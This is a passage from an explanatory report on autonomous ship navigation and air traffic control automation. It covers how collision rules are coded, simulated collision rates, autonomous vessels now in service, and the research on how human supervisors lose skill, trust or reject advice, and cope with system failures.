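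The software next predicts how other vessels will move. The simplest method assumes that each will keep its course and speed, and calculates the closest approach as an ordinary bridge computer does. The software then compares possible turns and speed changes, picks one and sends it to the steering system, which must allow for the current and the ship's slow response. A mistake early in this process affects every later step. If the cameras and radar miss a boat, the ship may run it down even if the software chooses the manoeuvre perfectly from the data it has.

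### Turning the rules into code

Krasowski's team at Berkeley and Munich wrote the main encounter rules as tests on position, heading and speed. Krasowski, Schärdinger and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligent Sailing Model for Open Sea Navigation*, first check whether two ships could collide within a set time if neither changed course or speed. If so, the program sorts the encounter as follows:

| Encounter | What the program checks | Duty of its own ship |
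|---|---|---|
| Head-on | The other ship is ahead, on a nearly opposite course | Turn right, as the other ship must too |
| Crossing from the right | The other ship is to the right and heading left | Give way |
| Overtaking | Its own ship is behind, faster, and within 67.5 degrees of the other's course | Give way |
| Crossing from the left, or being overtaken | The same tests with the ships' roles swapped | Hold course and speed |

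In the earlier example, two ships are on a collision course, one steering north and the other west. The westbound ship is 45 degrees to the right of the northbound ship's bow and heading left, so a program on the northbound ship would class this as a crossing and give way.

The program also needs a deadline. Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues (2025), in *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning*, express the duty to give way in temporal logic, a notation for statements about when things must happen. In words, their rule is:

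always: if an encounter lasts for time p, then the ship makes the required turn within a further time m, and is off the collision course within a further time 2m

With invented values of 1 minute for p and 3 minutes for m, a ship whose encounter began at 12:00 would have to turn by 12:04 and be clear of the collision course by 12:07. A computer can also calculate how close the ship came to breaking the rule. Müller and colleagues used this margin to search for movements by the other ship that would make their program fail, then trained the program on those cases. The retrained program followed the rules more consistently, but they tested it only on the duty to give way, with two ships on the open sea.

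### What resists coding

The COLREGs define a head-on encounter as one between ships on opposite or nearly opposite courses, but they don't give an angle. Earlier studies used limits of 5 or 15 degrees either side, according to *COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation* (2026). Suppose two ships of equal speed are on a collision course, one steering north and the other 8 degrees west of south. Under a 15-degree limit this is a head-on encounter and both turn right, but under a 5-degree limit it is a crossing and the southbound ship must hold its course. If it does, an officer on the northbound ship who expects both to turn may turn too little. The COLREGs require an officer who is in doubt to treat the encounter as head-on, but a programmer has to decide how much uncertainty counts as doubt.

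The COLREGs also require a ship that gives way to take early and substantial action, so that the other crew can see what it is doing. What counts as early and substantial depends on the ship and the visibility. A loaded tanker needs far more room than a small ferry, and a small turn that is obvious by day may be hard to notice on radar. Programmers can set limits for each type of ship and for different conditions. That is a lot of work, and the limits will be arbitrary in borderline cases, but it doesn't seem impossible.

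"Good seamanship" is harder to code because seafarers disagree about it. In He's survey about a small vessel blocking a large ship's channel, almost all of the ten junior officers preferred to run aground rather than hit the vessel. Tanker masters said the captain of a fully loaded supertanker would hit it, since such a ship handles very badly and could spill oil if it grounded. Other masters put human life first. The survey was small and the case extreme, but a programmer would have to choose one of these answers in advance for every ship that used the software.

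The rules can also give a ship contradictory duties when three or more ships meet. Suppose a ship is on a collision course with two others, one crossing from the right and one from the left. It must give way to the ship on the right by turning or slowing, but hold its course and speed for the ship on the left. An officer would probably slow down early, before either duty began, or call one of the ships by radio. The COLREGs allow a departure from the rules to avoid immediate danger, but don't specify what to do instead.

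Computing power is not the main obstacle. *COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation* describes a simulation in which an autonomous ship met head-on and crossing traffic near shallow water. In the busier of two scenarios, the ship stayed at least 597 metres from the others, and the average calculation took less than a thousandth of a second. People still have to specify which duty takes priority when the software can't meet both.

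### How often do the programs collide?

Simulated collision rates range from zero to 68%, mostly because researchers set very different tests. Krasowski and colleagues ran 4,049 critical scenarios on the open sea. *JaxNaviSim* (Pham, Brahmanage and colleagues, 2026) used a year of AIS records from the Singapore Strait, one of the world's busiest waterways. In *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) trained software to cause a collision by steering two other ships.

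| Test | Other ships | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Krasowski and colleagues, open sea | All follow the same coded rules | None |
| Pham and colleagues, traffic lanes and junctions | All run copies of the same learned program | 7–14% with the safest program in each area |
| Pham and colleagues, anchorages | Recorded ships, mostly at anchor | 20–45% |
| The same, with a safety check added | Recorded ships, mostly at anchor | 1–3% |
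| Sitorus and colleagues | Two ships trying to cause a collision | 68% |

In the anchorage tests, the program learned by copying the tracks of real cargo ships and tankers, with no coded traffic rules. It reached its destination on 78–93% of passages, but often passed through another ship on the way. In the worst of the four areas, its median closest distance to another hull was 8.5 metres, compared with 76 metres for the real ships. Further training helped it reach its destination more often but hardly changed how often it collided, so copying good navigators is evidently not enough to teach a program to avoid collisions.

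The safety check worked much better. Before each move, it predicted where nearby ships would be if they kept their course and speed. If the hulls would overlap, it substituted a turn or a slower speed. This cut collisions by more than 90%, to between 1.1% and 3.4% of passages. Those rates are still far too high for service, since a ship making one such passage a day would have 4 to 12 collisions a year.

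The check also stopped helping when Pham and colleagues added random errors of 10 metres or more to the positions. That test may be harsher than real conditions, because real position errors usually drift instead of jumping at every step, and tracking software smooths out some of the jumps. Still, a safety system this sensitive needs testing with real sensors before anyone relies on it.

The 68% figure from Sitorus and colleagues measures how often the ship collided when other ships were trying to hit it, not how often it would collide in normal traffic. The hostile ships could each change course up to five times, by as much as 30 degrees, and their software had been trained on the same 100 traffic cases. Against a version of the avoidance system that turned left instead of right, the same attackers caused only 19 collisions in 100 cases. After retraining against both versions, they caused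 55. The collision rate therefore depends heavily on whether the attackers have been trained against the system they face. Such tests are most useful for finding weaknesses that designers can then fix, such as ways two ships can trap a third.

Buyers of commercial systems need a common test with published scores. The classification society DNV has a set of 55 benchmark encounters, and the Dutch research institute MARIN used them to test the commercial program VOYAGER AI. MarineLink's *Robosys Validates VOYAGER AI Maritime Autonomy Software* (2026) describes the encounters, which include several ships at once, but gives no pass rate.

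### Ships in service

Japan has gone furthest in putting autonomous navigation into ordinary service. The Nippon Foundation, a charity, started the MEGURI2040 programme in 2020 to ease crew shortages and reduce accidents. Four of the programme's ships passed government inspection as autonomous vessels between December 2025 and March 2026, according to the foundation's *World's 1st Simultaneous Monitoring and Support for Multiple Autonomous Vessels* (2026). All four have begun commercial voyages using autonomous navigation.

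The Nippon Foundation rates the ships at "Level 4", a term borrowed from self-driving cars. It means the system can navigate without human intervention in a designated area under certain conditions. The rating describes what the system can do, not how much of each voyage the crew leaves to it. The passenger ferry Olympia Dream Seto makes four round trips a day on a 70-minute route and can carry 500 people, according to the foundation's *World's First Fully Autonomous Passenger Ferry to Start Commercial Service in Japan*. JST, Japan's science and technology agency, reported that in a demonstration the ferry detected a ship ahead and changed its route by itself. But the ferry's operator planned to make full use of the system only after the crew was more familiar with it.

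The cargo ship Hokuren Maru No. 2 probably has the hardest route of the four. It sails about 1,600 kilometres on each round trip between Kushiro and Hitachi, through thick fog and areas crowded with fishing boats. A good record there would be stronger evidence than the same record on a short, sheltered crossing.

Norway's container ship Yara Birkeland is well behind its original schedule. gCaptain reported that it was planned to operate remotely in 2019 and fully autonomously from 2020. The ship carries fertiliser on an 11-nautical-mile trip that takes about an hour. Yara, the company it sails for, says the ship completed its first fully autonomous voyage in March 2023 under human supervision. Kongsberg, which developed the ship's technology, says the crew has since fallen from five to three, but the law still requires people on the bridge.

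In February 2026 one person ashore began supervising three cargo ships, Yara Birkeland, Marit and Therese, at the same time. This person worked with bridge teams on board, according to Workboat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone*, so the trial tested supervision from shore rather than sailing without crews. Krogness's *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner* reports that in July Marit still had two people aboard while its operator waited for approval to remove them.

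China's Zhi Fei has carried containers commercially between Qingdao and Dongjiakou since April 2022, and its crew, a shore station or the software can navigate it. *Chinese Ship Completes First Autonomous Docking and Cargo Handling* (The Maritime Executive, 2026) reports that it made 353 voyages in 2025 and first docked autonomously in February 2026. Its operator says the ship needs 30% fewer crew and has made over a million independent decisions in 48,000 nautical miles. At its top speed of 12 knots, that distance takes 4,000 hours, which works out to a decision about every 14 seconds. Most were presumably routine, and the total is weak evidence of how the software handles a difficult encounter.

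Shorter trials have taken place in busy ports and for navies. In 2026 the 135-metre inland container ship Letitia sailed between terminals through Rotterdam's traffic with a skipper on board who remained responsible, according to The Maritime Executive's *Rotterdam Demonstration Marks Milestone in Autonomous Inland Shipping*. In a test lasting about three and a half hours off Long Beach, California, HD Hyundai and Anduril showed the US Navy a 368-ton vessel that navigated autonomously and responded to system failures while shore stations monitored the test (The Maritime Executive's *HD Hyundai and Anduril Demonstrate Autonomous Vessel for US Navy*).

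| Ship | Route | On board | Who or what navigates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four MEGURI2040 ships | Japanese coastal and ferry routes | Crew | Software in set areas and conditions, otherwise the crew |
| Yara Birkeland | 11 nautical miles in Norway | Bridge team | Software on some voyages, under supervision |
| Zhi Fei | Up to 89 nautical miles in China | Reduced crew | Crew, shore station or software |
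| Letitia | Port of Rotterdam | Skipper | Software, under the skipper's supervision |
| Reach Remote 1 | Work at sea | Nobody | People ashore |

These services show that the equipment can work on real routes, but not that it could do so without the crew. The announcements from Japan and China give the number of ships, voyages and miles, but not how often someone took over from the software. An intervention count alone wouldn't show how often the crew was needed, because a cautious officer may take over when the software was about to turn anyway. Replaying each case in a simulator could show what would have happened if the officer had waited.

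Some in the industry doubt that removing the crew is a sensible goal. Torsten Pedersen, who manages the container line CMA CGM's owned fleet, is enthusiastic about an AI look-out assistant he introduced on 100 ships at an earlier company. But he doesn't expect to see unmanned ships in his lifetime, except in trials, because nobody wants a ship stuck in the Pacific with no one aboard (The Maritime Executive's *AI Navigation's Advocates Put a Premium on Human Skill*).

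A planned compromise would keep the crew but leave the bridge empty at times. MarineLink's *ABS and Partners to Develop Conditional Unmanned Bridge* (2026) describes four companies' concept for a very large ore carrier whose bridge would be unmanned only in low-risk conditions such as the open ocean. The automation would avoid the hardest traffic, since more than half of ship accidents happen in coastal port waters, according to He. The plan also answers Pedersen's objection, because engineers would still be aboard to repair the ship. But the owner would save less, because it would still have to pay, feed and house a crew.

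### When the other ship doesn't answer

Crewed and crewless ships will have to share the water for decades. The clean result from Krasowski and colleagues depended on every ship following the same rules. They left out the rule for last-minute manoeuvres because it isn't needed if all ships follow the other rules, but it may be the most important rule in mixed traffic.

Suppose the westbound ship in the crossing example has no crew. It should hold its course while the northbound ship gives way, but the northbound officer hasn't noticed it. A human officer on the westbound ship would sound the whistle, call on the radio and use the reply, or the lack of one, to judge when to stop waiting. A program can sound a whistle too, but it needs a rule for when to stop holding course. Waiting too long may leave the ship no room to turn, but if it turns too soon, the other ship may turn at the same moment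 and put them back on a collision course.

The reverse case, in which the crewless ship must give way, is less dangerous. An officer on a crewed ship may call to ask what the other ship will do and get no reply, but can still follow the COLREGs, which don't require ships to agree by radio. The lack of a reply matters more when local custom differs from the rules, or when several ships have conflicting duties and someone has to propose a solution.

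Small boats make this worse. He describes fishing boats that stop or turn abruptly, with crews who may not know the rules or use the radio. Crews might also learn that crewless ships always yield, and start cutting across in front of them. An operator ashore could answer the radio for a crewless ship, but an operator looking after three ships can hold only one conversation at a time.

### What a shore centre needs from a crewless ship

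Today, a VTS operator who sees two ships converging calls the bridge. With a crewless ship, the operator first has to know whom to call. IALA's *VTS Interaction with a Mix of Conventional, Automated and Autonomous Ships* (2024), a draft guideline, would have VTS centres track in real time who commands each ship, how to reach that person and how autonomously the ship is operating. If several remote centres can control the ship, the VTS must also know which one has control.

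An earlier draft, IALA's *Provision of VTS to Autonomous and Conventional Ships*, assumed that ships would have to broadcast who or what was in command. It also had a heading, with no text under it yet, for cases in which a VTS instructs a remote centre to take control of a fully autonomous ship to prevent an accident. That would go further than the usual VTS instruction today, which lets the master decide how to carry it out.

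Digital messages create another problem. Every ship on a shared VHF channel hears both sides of a conversation, so when the VTS tells one ship to wait outside a shipping channel, the others know it will wait. If the VTS sends that instruction to a crewless ship as data, nearby crews may not know about it. IALA suggests that centres may have to send some messages by voice and data in parallel. Ports have begun testing data exchange with ships. NYK's autonomous-capable car carrier Elder Leader, sailing with a full crew, exchanged route data with the port's traffic systems when it first called at Singapore (Ship & Bunker's *NYK Brings Autonomous Car Carrier to Singapore on Maiden Call*).

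IALA's VTS committee completed the draft guideline in 2024, but the IALA council did not approve it. According to IALA's *Update on additional guidance on interaction between VTS and participating ships* (2025), council members wanted one combined guideline on autonomous ships, with annexes, instead of a separate one from each committee. The VTS committee noted that nobody had objected to the content. An IALA panel then asked for all work on autonomous ships to stop until IALA had agreed an overarching recommendation, and the committee suspended its work on the subject.

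The committee thought the need was too pressing to wait. By March 2025 it had begun new guidance on how VTS centres and ships interact in general, which would help centres plan for mixed traffic and choose suitable software. IMO has since adopted the MASS Code, so crewless cargo ships now have an international code to follow, but IALA does not appear to have published the finished guidance for the shore centres that will have to deal with them.

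## What happens to safety when people only supervise?

Most of the newer systems keep a person in charge. Officers stay aboard Japan's autonomous ships, and American traffic managers can reject any reroute that SMART recommends. The software is meant to do the routine work while a person catches its mistakes. Experiments suggest that people get worse at catching mistakes as the software does more, although the size of the effect varies and many of the participants were students.

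When people only supervise, their attention falls if little happens, their mental picture of the traffic fades, and their skills weaken without practice. They also accept some bad advice from the automation and reject some good advice. A remedy for one of these problems may not help with another. For example, an explanation on the display won't help a controller who is out of practice at separating traffic by hand.

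### The hardest tasks with the least practice

*Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Bainbridge (1983), makes the classic argument, mainly about industrial plants but with some examples from aircraft cockpits. It explains that designers who consider operators unreliable try to automate their work away. This leaves operators with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate, including taking over when the system fails.

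Operators usually take over when something has already gone wrong and normal actions no longer work. They then need more skill than usual, but have had less practice than someone who runs the plant by hand every day. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need an operator to step in, may require the most spending on operator training.

Experienced operators make a few smooth corrections, but operators who are out of practice overshoot and have to correct again. They also find it hard to tell whether a fault or their own clumsy action caused an odd response. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge reported a concern that the first supervisors of automated plants relied on skills they had learned by hand, which later generations would lack. Today's air traffic controllers would be in the same position as those first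 supervisors.

*Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* applies this argument to ships and cites the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009. An airspeed sensor gave faulty readings, the automatic flight system handed control to the crew, and the aircraft stalled over the Atlantic. Investigators listed a lack of training in manual flying at high altitude as a contributing cause. This differs slightly from skill loss, since pilots can't lose a skill they never practised, but in both cases the crew lacks the skill they need when the automation disconnects.

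### Watching for something that rarely happens

A supervisor also has to notice when a takeover is necessary. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. Supervisors therefore need an alarm to alert them, but somebody still has to notice if the alarm fails.

Reliable software makes supervising harder. Suppose a program gives a controller 30 recommendations an hour, and one in 10,000 is dangerous. A controller who directs traffic for four hours a shift, about the American average, will see a dangerous one roughly once every 83 shifts. Until then, accepting the advice is always right. Making the supervisor keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

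Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If something is pushing a ship off course, an autopilot may keep it on course by applying more and more rudder, and the officer may not notice the problem until the rudder can turn no further. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to detect such unusual changes and to make their own failures obvious.

Bainbridge also doubted that people could check a computer's decisions. If a company installs a computer because it weighs more factors more quickly than people can, nobody can confirm in real time that it is deciding correctly. The supervisor can judge only whether the result looks acceptable, and Bainbridge called such monitoring "an impossible task". This is partly too pessimistic for separating aircraft. Finding a climb that solves a conflict may take a long search, but checking a proposed climb against nearby traffic is much easier,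 and a second program can help. The argument applies better to SMART's forecasts, which nobody can test until the traffic and weather arrive.

### Losing the picture of the traffic

People who are actively controlling a system remember their own predictions and plans as well as the current readings. Bainbridge noted that plant operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build up this knowledge. A controller who suddenly takes over from software can see where the aircraft are, but has no plan for them yet.

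Metzger and Parasuraman compared active control with passive monitoring in a simulator in 2001. According to *Active Control versus Passive Monitoring in Air Traffic Control*, a later summary of their study, certified controllers handled the same traffic in both roles. As active controllers, they found and resolved conflicts. As monitors, they only clicked a button when they noticed a conflict, because the pilots were responsible for separation. The sector held an average of 11 aircraft in moderate traffic and 17 in heavy traffic. Accounts differ on whether 14 or 18 controllers took part.

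In heavy traffic, the controllers spotted conflicts almost two minutes later when they were monitoring than when they were in control. Two airliners meeting head-on get about 31 miles closer in that time. In moderate traffic, monitoring caused no delay. The controllers missed 15% of potential conflicts in moderate traffic and 65% in heavy traffic, with no significant difference between monitoring and being in control. Monitoring didn't reduce their workload.

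The delay was measured only for conflicts that the controllers noticed, about a third of them in heavy traffic. The controllers were also unused to traffic without fixed routes, and they were supervising pilots instead of software. The exact figure may therefore not apply to automated control. However, the delay appeared in heavy traffic, when controllers have the least time to spare.

In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) tested how people supervise software. They trained 204 students to manage a simple sector with about eight aircraft at a time. For half the students, the software highlighted aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the students had to judge whether the aircraft would conflict and then act. For the other half, the software resolved conflicts by itself. In both groups, it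 failed on six of 30 conflicts, which the students then had to find and resolve.

Students whose software resolved conflicts were slower to deal with those it missed. Students in both groups also resolved fewer missed conflicts when they felt busier or more tired than usual. The participants were novices, and real software that failed on one conflict in five would never enter service. But the result fits an earlier analysis of many studies, cited by Griffiths and colleagues, which found that more automation generally improved routine performance and reduced workload but made people worse at taking over. Wickens (2021), in *The higher the tree, the harder it falls*, compares automation to a tree, since taller trees do more damage when they fall.

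Supervised automation can be safer than manual control even if supervisors are slower to take over. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a controller working by hand mishandles 10 conflicts in a million and software mishandles 20. If a supervisor catches 80% of the software's failures, four remain. If the supervisor catches only 40%, 12 remain, which is worse than working by hand. Whether supervised automation is safer can therefore depend on the catch rate, which falls as the supervisor becomes less involved.

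### Trusting the wrong advice

Trust is useful when it matches how well a tool works in a given situation. *Trustworthy AI* (2025), a study of British air traffic control, describes trust as varying in degree across the situations where a tool is used. A controller might reasonably trust conflict detection for level flights but doubt it for climbing ones.

Another recent experiment shows how people can come to depend on an alert. In it, 192 people did a similar simulated task, but their automation failed only once. The table compares the other groups with people who had only automatic resolution.

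| Help from the software | What failed | People who missed the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic resolution only | Resolution | Baseline |
| Highlighting and automatic resolution | Resolution only | 8 percentage points fewer |
| Highlighting and automatic resolution | Both | 15 percentage points more |
| Highlighting only | Highlighting | 42 percentage points more |

When the highlighting worked, it gave people a second check on the software that resolved conflicts, and they noticed that software's failure about 24 seconds sooner. But when the highlighting failed, many people didn't look elsewhere. Highlighting had better results in the experiment by Griffiths and colleagues, perhaps because six failures taught the students not to rely on it. A second check is most useful if it keeps working when the first fails, so the two programs should not depend on the same data.

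People can also reject good advice. Leonardo Times describes an earlier experiment in which 16 controllers received suggestions for resolving conflicts they had resolved in a previous session. Half the suggestions replayed the controller's own solution, and half replayed a colleague's different but workable solution. Controllers accepted their own solutions more often and more quickly, but still rejected them 25% of the time when they thought a machine had produced them.

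A follow-up gives only weak support for the idea that this is prejudice against machines. Westin, Borst and Hilburn, in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, tested 14 Swedish controllers, nine of them trainees. They told the five experienced controllers that some advice came from a person and some from automation. The five accepted 19 of 20 suggestions, whatever the supposed source, but in a questionnaire they rated the "human" advice as somewhat safer.

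Individual controllers also vary in how they solve the same problem. Only ten of the 14 handled a repeated conflict the same way all four times, even though the researchers allowed four definitions of "the same way". Some controllers in the original experiment may have changed their minds.

It may be more worrying that participants accepted nearly all the suggestions, because two said they had accepted some they disagreed with. However, the researchers had told everyone that the advice would always resolve the conflict, so accepting it was safe. In real traffic, according to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), software may solve one conflict and create another, or lack information the controller has.

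### Is it different at sea?

People usually have more time to take over on a ship. In the earlier crossing example, two ships approach each other at about 19 knots, so a two-minute delay brings them 0.6 nautical miles closer. That delay may be tolerable in open water, but not in a narrow channel with a small boat ahead. Someone ashore also has to work out the situation from cameras and instruments, and can't feel the ship move or step outside to look.

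*Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) examines 100 studies of autonomous and remotely operated ships. It finds that unsafe actions by operators cluster around handovers and emergencies. It distinguishes an operator who watches and decides whether to step in from one who waits until the system requests help. The first has to stay alert through long quiet periods, while the second depends entirely on the software to detect its own difficulties.

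Evidence on takeover times is weaker for shipping than for aviation. In *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, Wróbel, Formela and colleagues used expert judgement to estimate how much time an operator needs to take control of an ocean-going merchant ship safely. Such estimates can guide designers, but people may misjudge how slowly they would react after hours of watching.

*Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) describes a more practical test, in which five people overrode a small autonomous vessel during a live trial. It also reports interviews in which experts had to imagine being a captain ashore responsible for ten ferries. Such interviews can reveal that a display is confusing, but not whether one person can safely look after ten ferries.

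### Do explanations help?

An explanation could help a supervisor reject bad advice, but most studies have measured whether people like or accept the advice. Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, added a heatmap to a program that resolves conflicts. They tested it on 11 experts, most of them instructors, and 10 students. Brain measurements suggested a lower workload with the heatmap, and participants were more willing to use the program. Their willingness makes the software easier to introduce, but a convincing explanation can also lead people to accept bad advice.

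A larger experiment found no general benefit. Westin, Borst and colleagues, in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, recruited 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden and could use the data from 32. The simplest display showed only the software's recommended heading. A fuller one added a diagram of the headings and speeds that would cause a conflict, and the fullest also explained in words how far apart the software aimed to keep the aircraft.

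More explanation had no significant overall effect, and in some cases controllers agreed less with the advice. Westin and colleagues suggest that the fuller displays showed controllers when the software was aiming for a different distance than they preferred. Lower agreement isn't necessarily a failure, because a good explanation should make people less likely to accept advice that doesn't suit the situation. The experiment did not test dangerous advice, so it could not show whether explanations have this effect.

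The best support comes from a 2017 simulation, summarised in *Ecological Interface Design for Fault Diagnosis of Automated Advice in ATC*, in which some advice rested on unreliable aircraft data. The researchers added visible links between each aircraft on the radar display and the diagram of safe manoeuvres. In complex traffic, these links made people significantly better at detecting and diagnosing the faults. This supports displays that let controllers compare advice with the underlying data, which is a more specific recommendation than explainable software in general.

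### Keeping people in the work

The most direct remedy is to keep part of the job manual. IFATCA, the international federation of air traffic controllers' associations, argues that controllers who rarely intervene lose the skills they need for unexpected events. It wants controllers to stay active in the core work while automation recommends and explains.

One way to do this is to have software control some flights and a person control others. *Flight-Based Control Allocation* (de Rooij, Tisza and Borst, 2024) explores this arrangement, which resembles EUROCONTROL's plan for Maastricht. The controller would keep practising the whole task, from finding a conflict to resolving it. Metzger and Parasuraman's results support this indirectly, since active controllers spotted conflicts sooner in heavy traffic. But a controller who concentrates on eight flights may know little about the software's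 other eight, which are the ones the controller would have to take over.

Another way is to divide the tasks. The European CODA project is developing a digital assistant that takes on routine tasks but never separates aircraft. *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) describes three modes for the assistant. In the first, it only informs the controller. In the second, it proposes a task and waits for approval. In the third, it starts the task, but the controller can still veto it.

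Routine tasks take up much of a controller's time, so handing them over to automation could help. But accepting a flight into the sector also gives the controller a chance to learn where it is going, and Bainbridge warned that taking away the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts harder. Bonelli (2026) reports in *Human Machine Performance Envelope* that four controllers tried CODA in a realistic simulation in Madrid in March 2025. Veyrié and colleagues present their own work as a design study and do not claim that it increases capacity.

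Software can also display questions to keep supervisors engaged. In *Situation Awareness Prompts*, Kim, Borst and Mulder (2022) had eight people monitor a fully automated sector while answering timed yes-or-no questions about the traffic. After harder questions, their workload rose less sharply when the automation failed. Their control of the traffic was not clearly safer or more efficient, but eight people are too few to rule out a modest benefit.

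A more ambitious idea is to reduce the automation when the controller's attention drops. *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation to Prevent Out-Of-The-Loop Phenomenon in Air Traffic Controllers* describes a simulator that returned some tasks to the controller when measured vigilance fell. In this mode, the simulator used an eye tracker to highlight any aircraft that had flown 1.5 miles (about 11 seconds at 480 knots) without the controller looking at it. It is hard to know why someone's performance has dropped, and the reason matters because a bored controller may need more to do, while a tired or overloaded one may need less.

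In *Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer*, Borghini, Latrach and colleagues (2026) tried to measure these states more precisely by recording the brain activity of 20 controllers handling more than 15 aircraft. They used the data from 17 of the controllers. Each controller worked for eight minutes with extensive automation, eight with ordinary tools and eight with automation that malfunctioned. In the last phase, the software sometimes marked a conflict as under control but did nothing about it.

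Controllers performed best when the brain measures of workload, attention, stress, vigilance and effort influenced one another more strongly. But a low self-rating raised the performance score, which was an expert's rating divided by the controller's own rating and by the time the controller took to answer a pop-up question. A controller with an expert rating of 2 out of 5 and a self-rating of 1 would score twice as high as an equally fast controller with two ratings of 5. Every controller also faced the malfunctions last, so tiredness could explain some of the change. These brain measures are not yet a sound basis for deciding when to hand work back.

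Regular manual practice has a good rationale but less direct evidence. Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control for a short period in every shift, or train on a simulator where that was impractical. Airline guidance already recommends that pilots regularly fly by hand. None of the controller experiments described here tested how much practice is enough. Practising in quiet traffic is safest but may not prepare a controller for a busy sector, while practising in busy traffic gives up some of the capacity the automation was meant to add. Simulators avoid this conflict, but instructors can only simulate faults that someone has anticipated.

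### How many ships can one person supervise?

A limit on how many ships one operator supervises has to allow for two ships needing help at once. Suppose each ship needs its operator to take over every 10 hours on average, each takeover lasts 20 minutes, and the ships' problems are independent.

| Ships per operator | Average time between takeovers | Chance that another ship needs help during a takeover | Average time between such overlaps |
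|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 hours | None | None |
| 3 | 3.3 hours | 6% | 52 hours |
| 5 | 2 hours | 12% | 16 hours |
| 10 | 1 hour | 26% | 4 hours |

Going from three ships to ten roughly triples the number of takeovers but makes overlaps about 13 times as frequent. The invented figures understate how often takeovers would overlap, because fog or a failed data link can affect several ships at once. A centre could handle more ships by keeping a spare operator ready, but that person would first have to understand the ship's situation.

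A safe limit therefore depends on how often ships need help and how long the help takes. The experiments described here do not provide those numbers. In the February trial in Norway, one person supervised three ships, but bridge teams were on board to help. Aircraft would need the same kind of limit, but their supervisors would have much less time to resolve an overlap.

### Does a person still decide?

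How much human approval adds to safety depends on the time and information available. A manager reviewing a SMART reroute may have time to consult colleagues and can fall back on the original route. A controller approving a turn may have less than a minute, but can compare the turn with the traffic on the display. A crew has only seconds to respond to a TCAS instruction and is supposed to obey it.

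Supervision is hardest when software acts unless someone objects. Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, call this management by exception and focus on the dilemma of when to step in. Suppose two aircraft will come too close in five minutes and the software has done nothing. A controller who acts now may disrupt a good plan the software was about to carry out. Waiting three minutes would show more clearly whether the software has failed, but leave only two minutes to take over. The controller would have to guess less if the software displayed its next planned instruction and when it would issue it.

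The assurance that a human always decides is therefore about authority, and does not show that the person will catch an error. Operators could test this by inserting wrong recommendations into simulator sessions and measuring how many of them supervisors reject, and how quickly. Even if supervisors caught all of 30 such errors, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 10%. The rate would probably be higher in daily work, where supervisors aren't expecting a test and may not have seen a bad recommendation for months.

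## What happens when an automated system fails in heavy traffic?

A supervisor who notices that the software has failed still has to manage the traffic. Software that lets more aircraft into a sector does not necessarily increase the number that people can handle without it. If the sector holds more than that number when the software fails, even an alert and well-practised controller will be overloaded for a while.

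### Nine minutes with too many aircraft

Suppose software can handle 40 aircraft in a sector, a controller alone can handle 15, and each aircraft takes 15 minutes to cross. The software fails when the sector is full, and neighbouring sectors immediately stop sending aircraft. If the 40 are spread evenly along their routes, about 2.7 leave every minute, so it takes a little over nine minutes to get down to 15. In general,

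time over the limit = crossing time × (1 − manual limit / aircraft present at the failure)

With only 20 aircraft in the sector, the excess would last less than four minutes. If no more aircraft enter, it can't last longer than the time an aircraft takes to cross the sector, but having more aircraft there will make the first few minutes worse.

Under the conflict formula from Welch and colleagues, unplanned traffic in a sector the size of their sample would produce about 13 conflicts during those nine minutes. Resolving them at 50 seconds each would take the controller nearly 11 minutes, on top of handovers.

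Traffic that software has been controlling already follows a plan, though. If every clearance the software issued will stay safe for the next 15 minutes without another instruction, the controller takes over 40 aircraft but few conflicts. British trainee controllers learn to issue only such clearances, a rule the Hawk program broke in its assessment. Following the rule uses up some of the capacity that automation adds.

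Assuming that entries stop at once is also optimistic, because the neighbouring controller must turn or hold even an aircraft that is two minutes from the boundary. If the count stays at 40 for three minutes before entries stop, the excess lasts more than 12 minutes. If the same software runs the neighbouring sectors and fails there too, they will all be over their limits and unable to help one another.

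### Where can traffic stop?

Traffic is easiest to stop on the ground, where an aircraft can wait at the gate with its engines off. But a ground stop only prevents new departures. Homeland Security News Wire's *When the Skies Stop* (2026) notes that when the FAA stopped departures nationwide in November 2026, aircraft already flying continued to their destinations or diverted.

In the air, crews can slow down a little, circle or divert, but all of these use fuel. Airliners normally carry enough fuel to reach an alternative airport and then circle for about half an hour. If hundreds of flights divert at once, the alternative airports may fill up.

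A ship can slow down or anchor, and it has fuel for days. However, a loaded tanker may need two miles or more to stop and steers badly at low speed, so stopping in a narrow channel with other ships behind may be more dangerous than carrying on. If a VTS centre loses its radar today, the officers on every ship can still keep clear of other ships. This is a strong fallback, but crewless ships would weaken it. If one person ashore supervised ten of them and the shore centre failed, all ten would have to rely on their own software at once.

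### The British flight-plan failure

On 28 August 2023, a busy public holiday, one valid flight plan shut down the program that prepares flight data for British controllers. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) traces the shutdown to the plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris.

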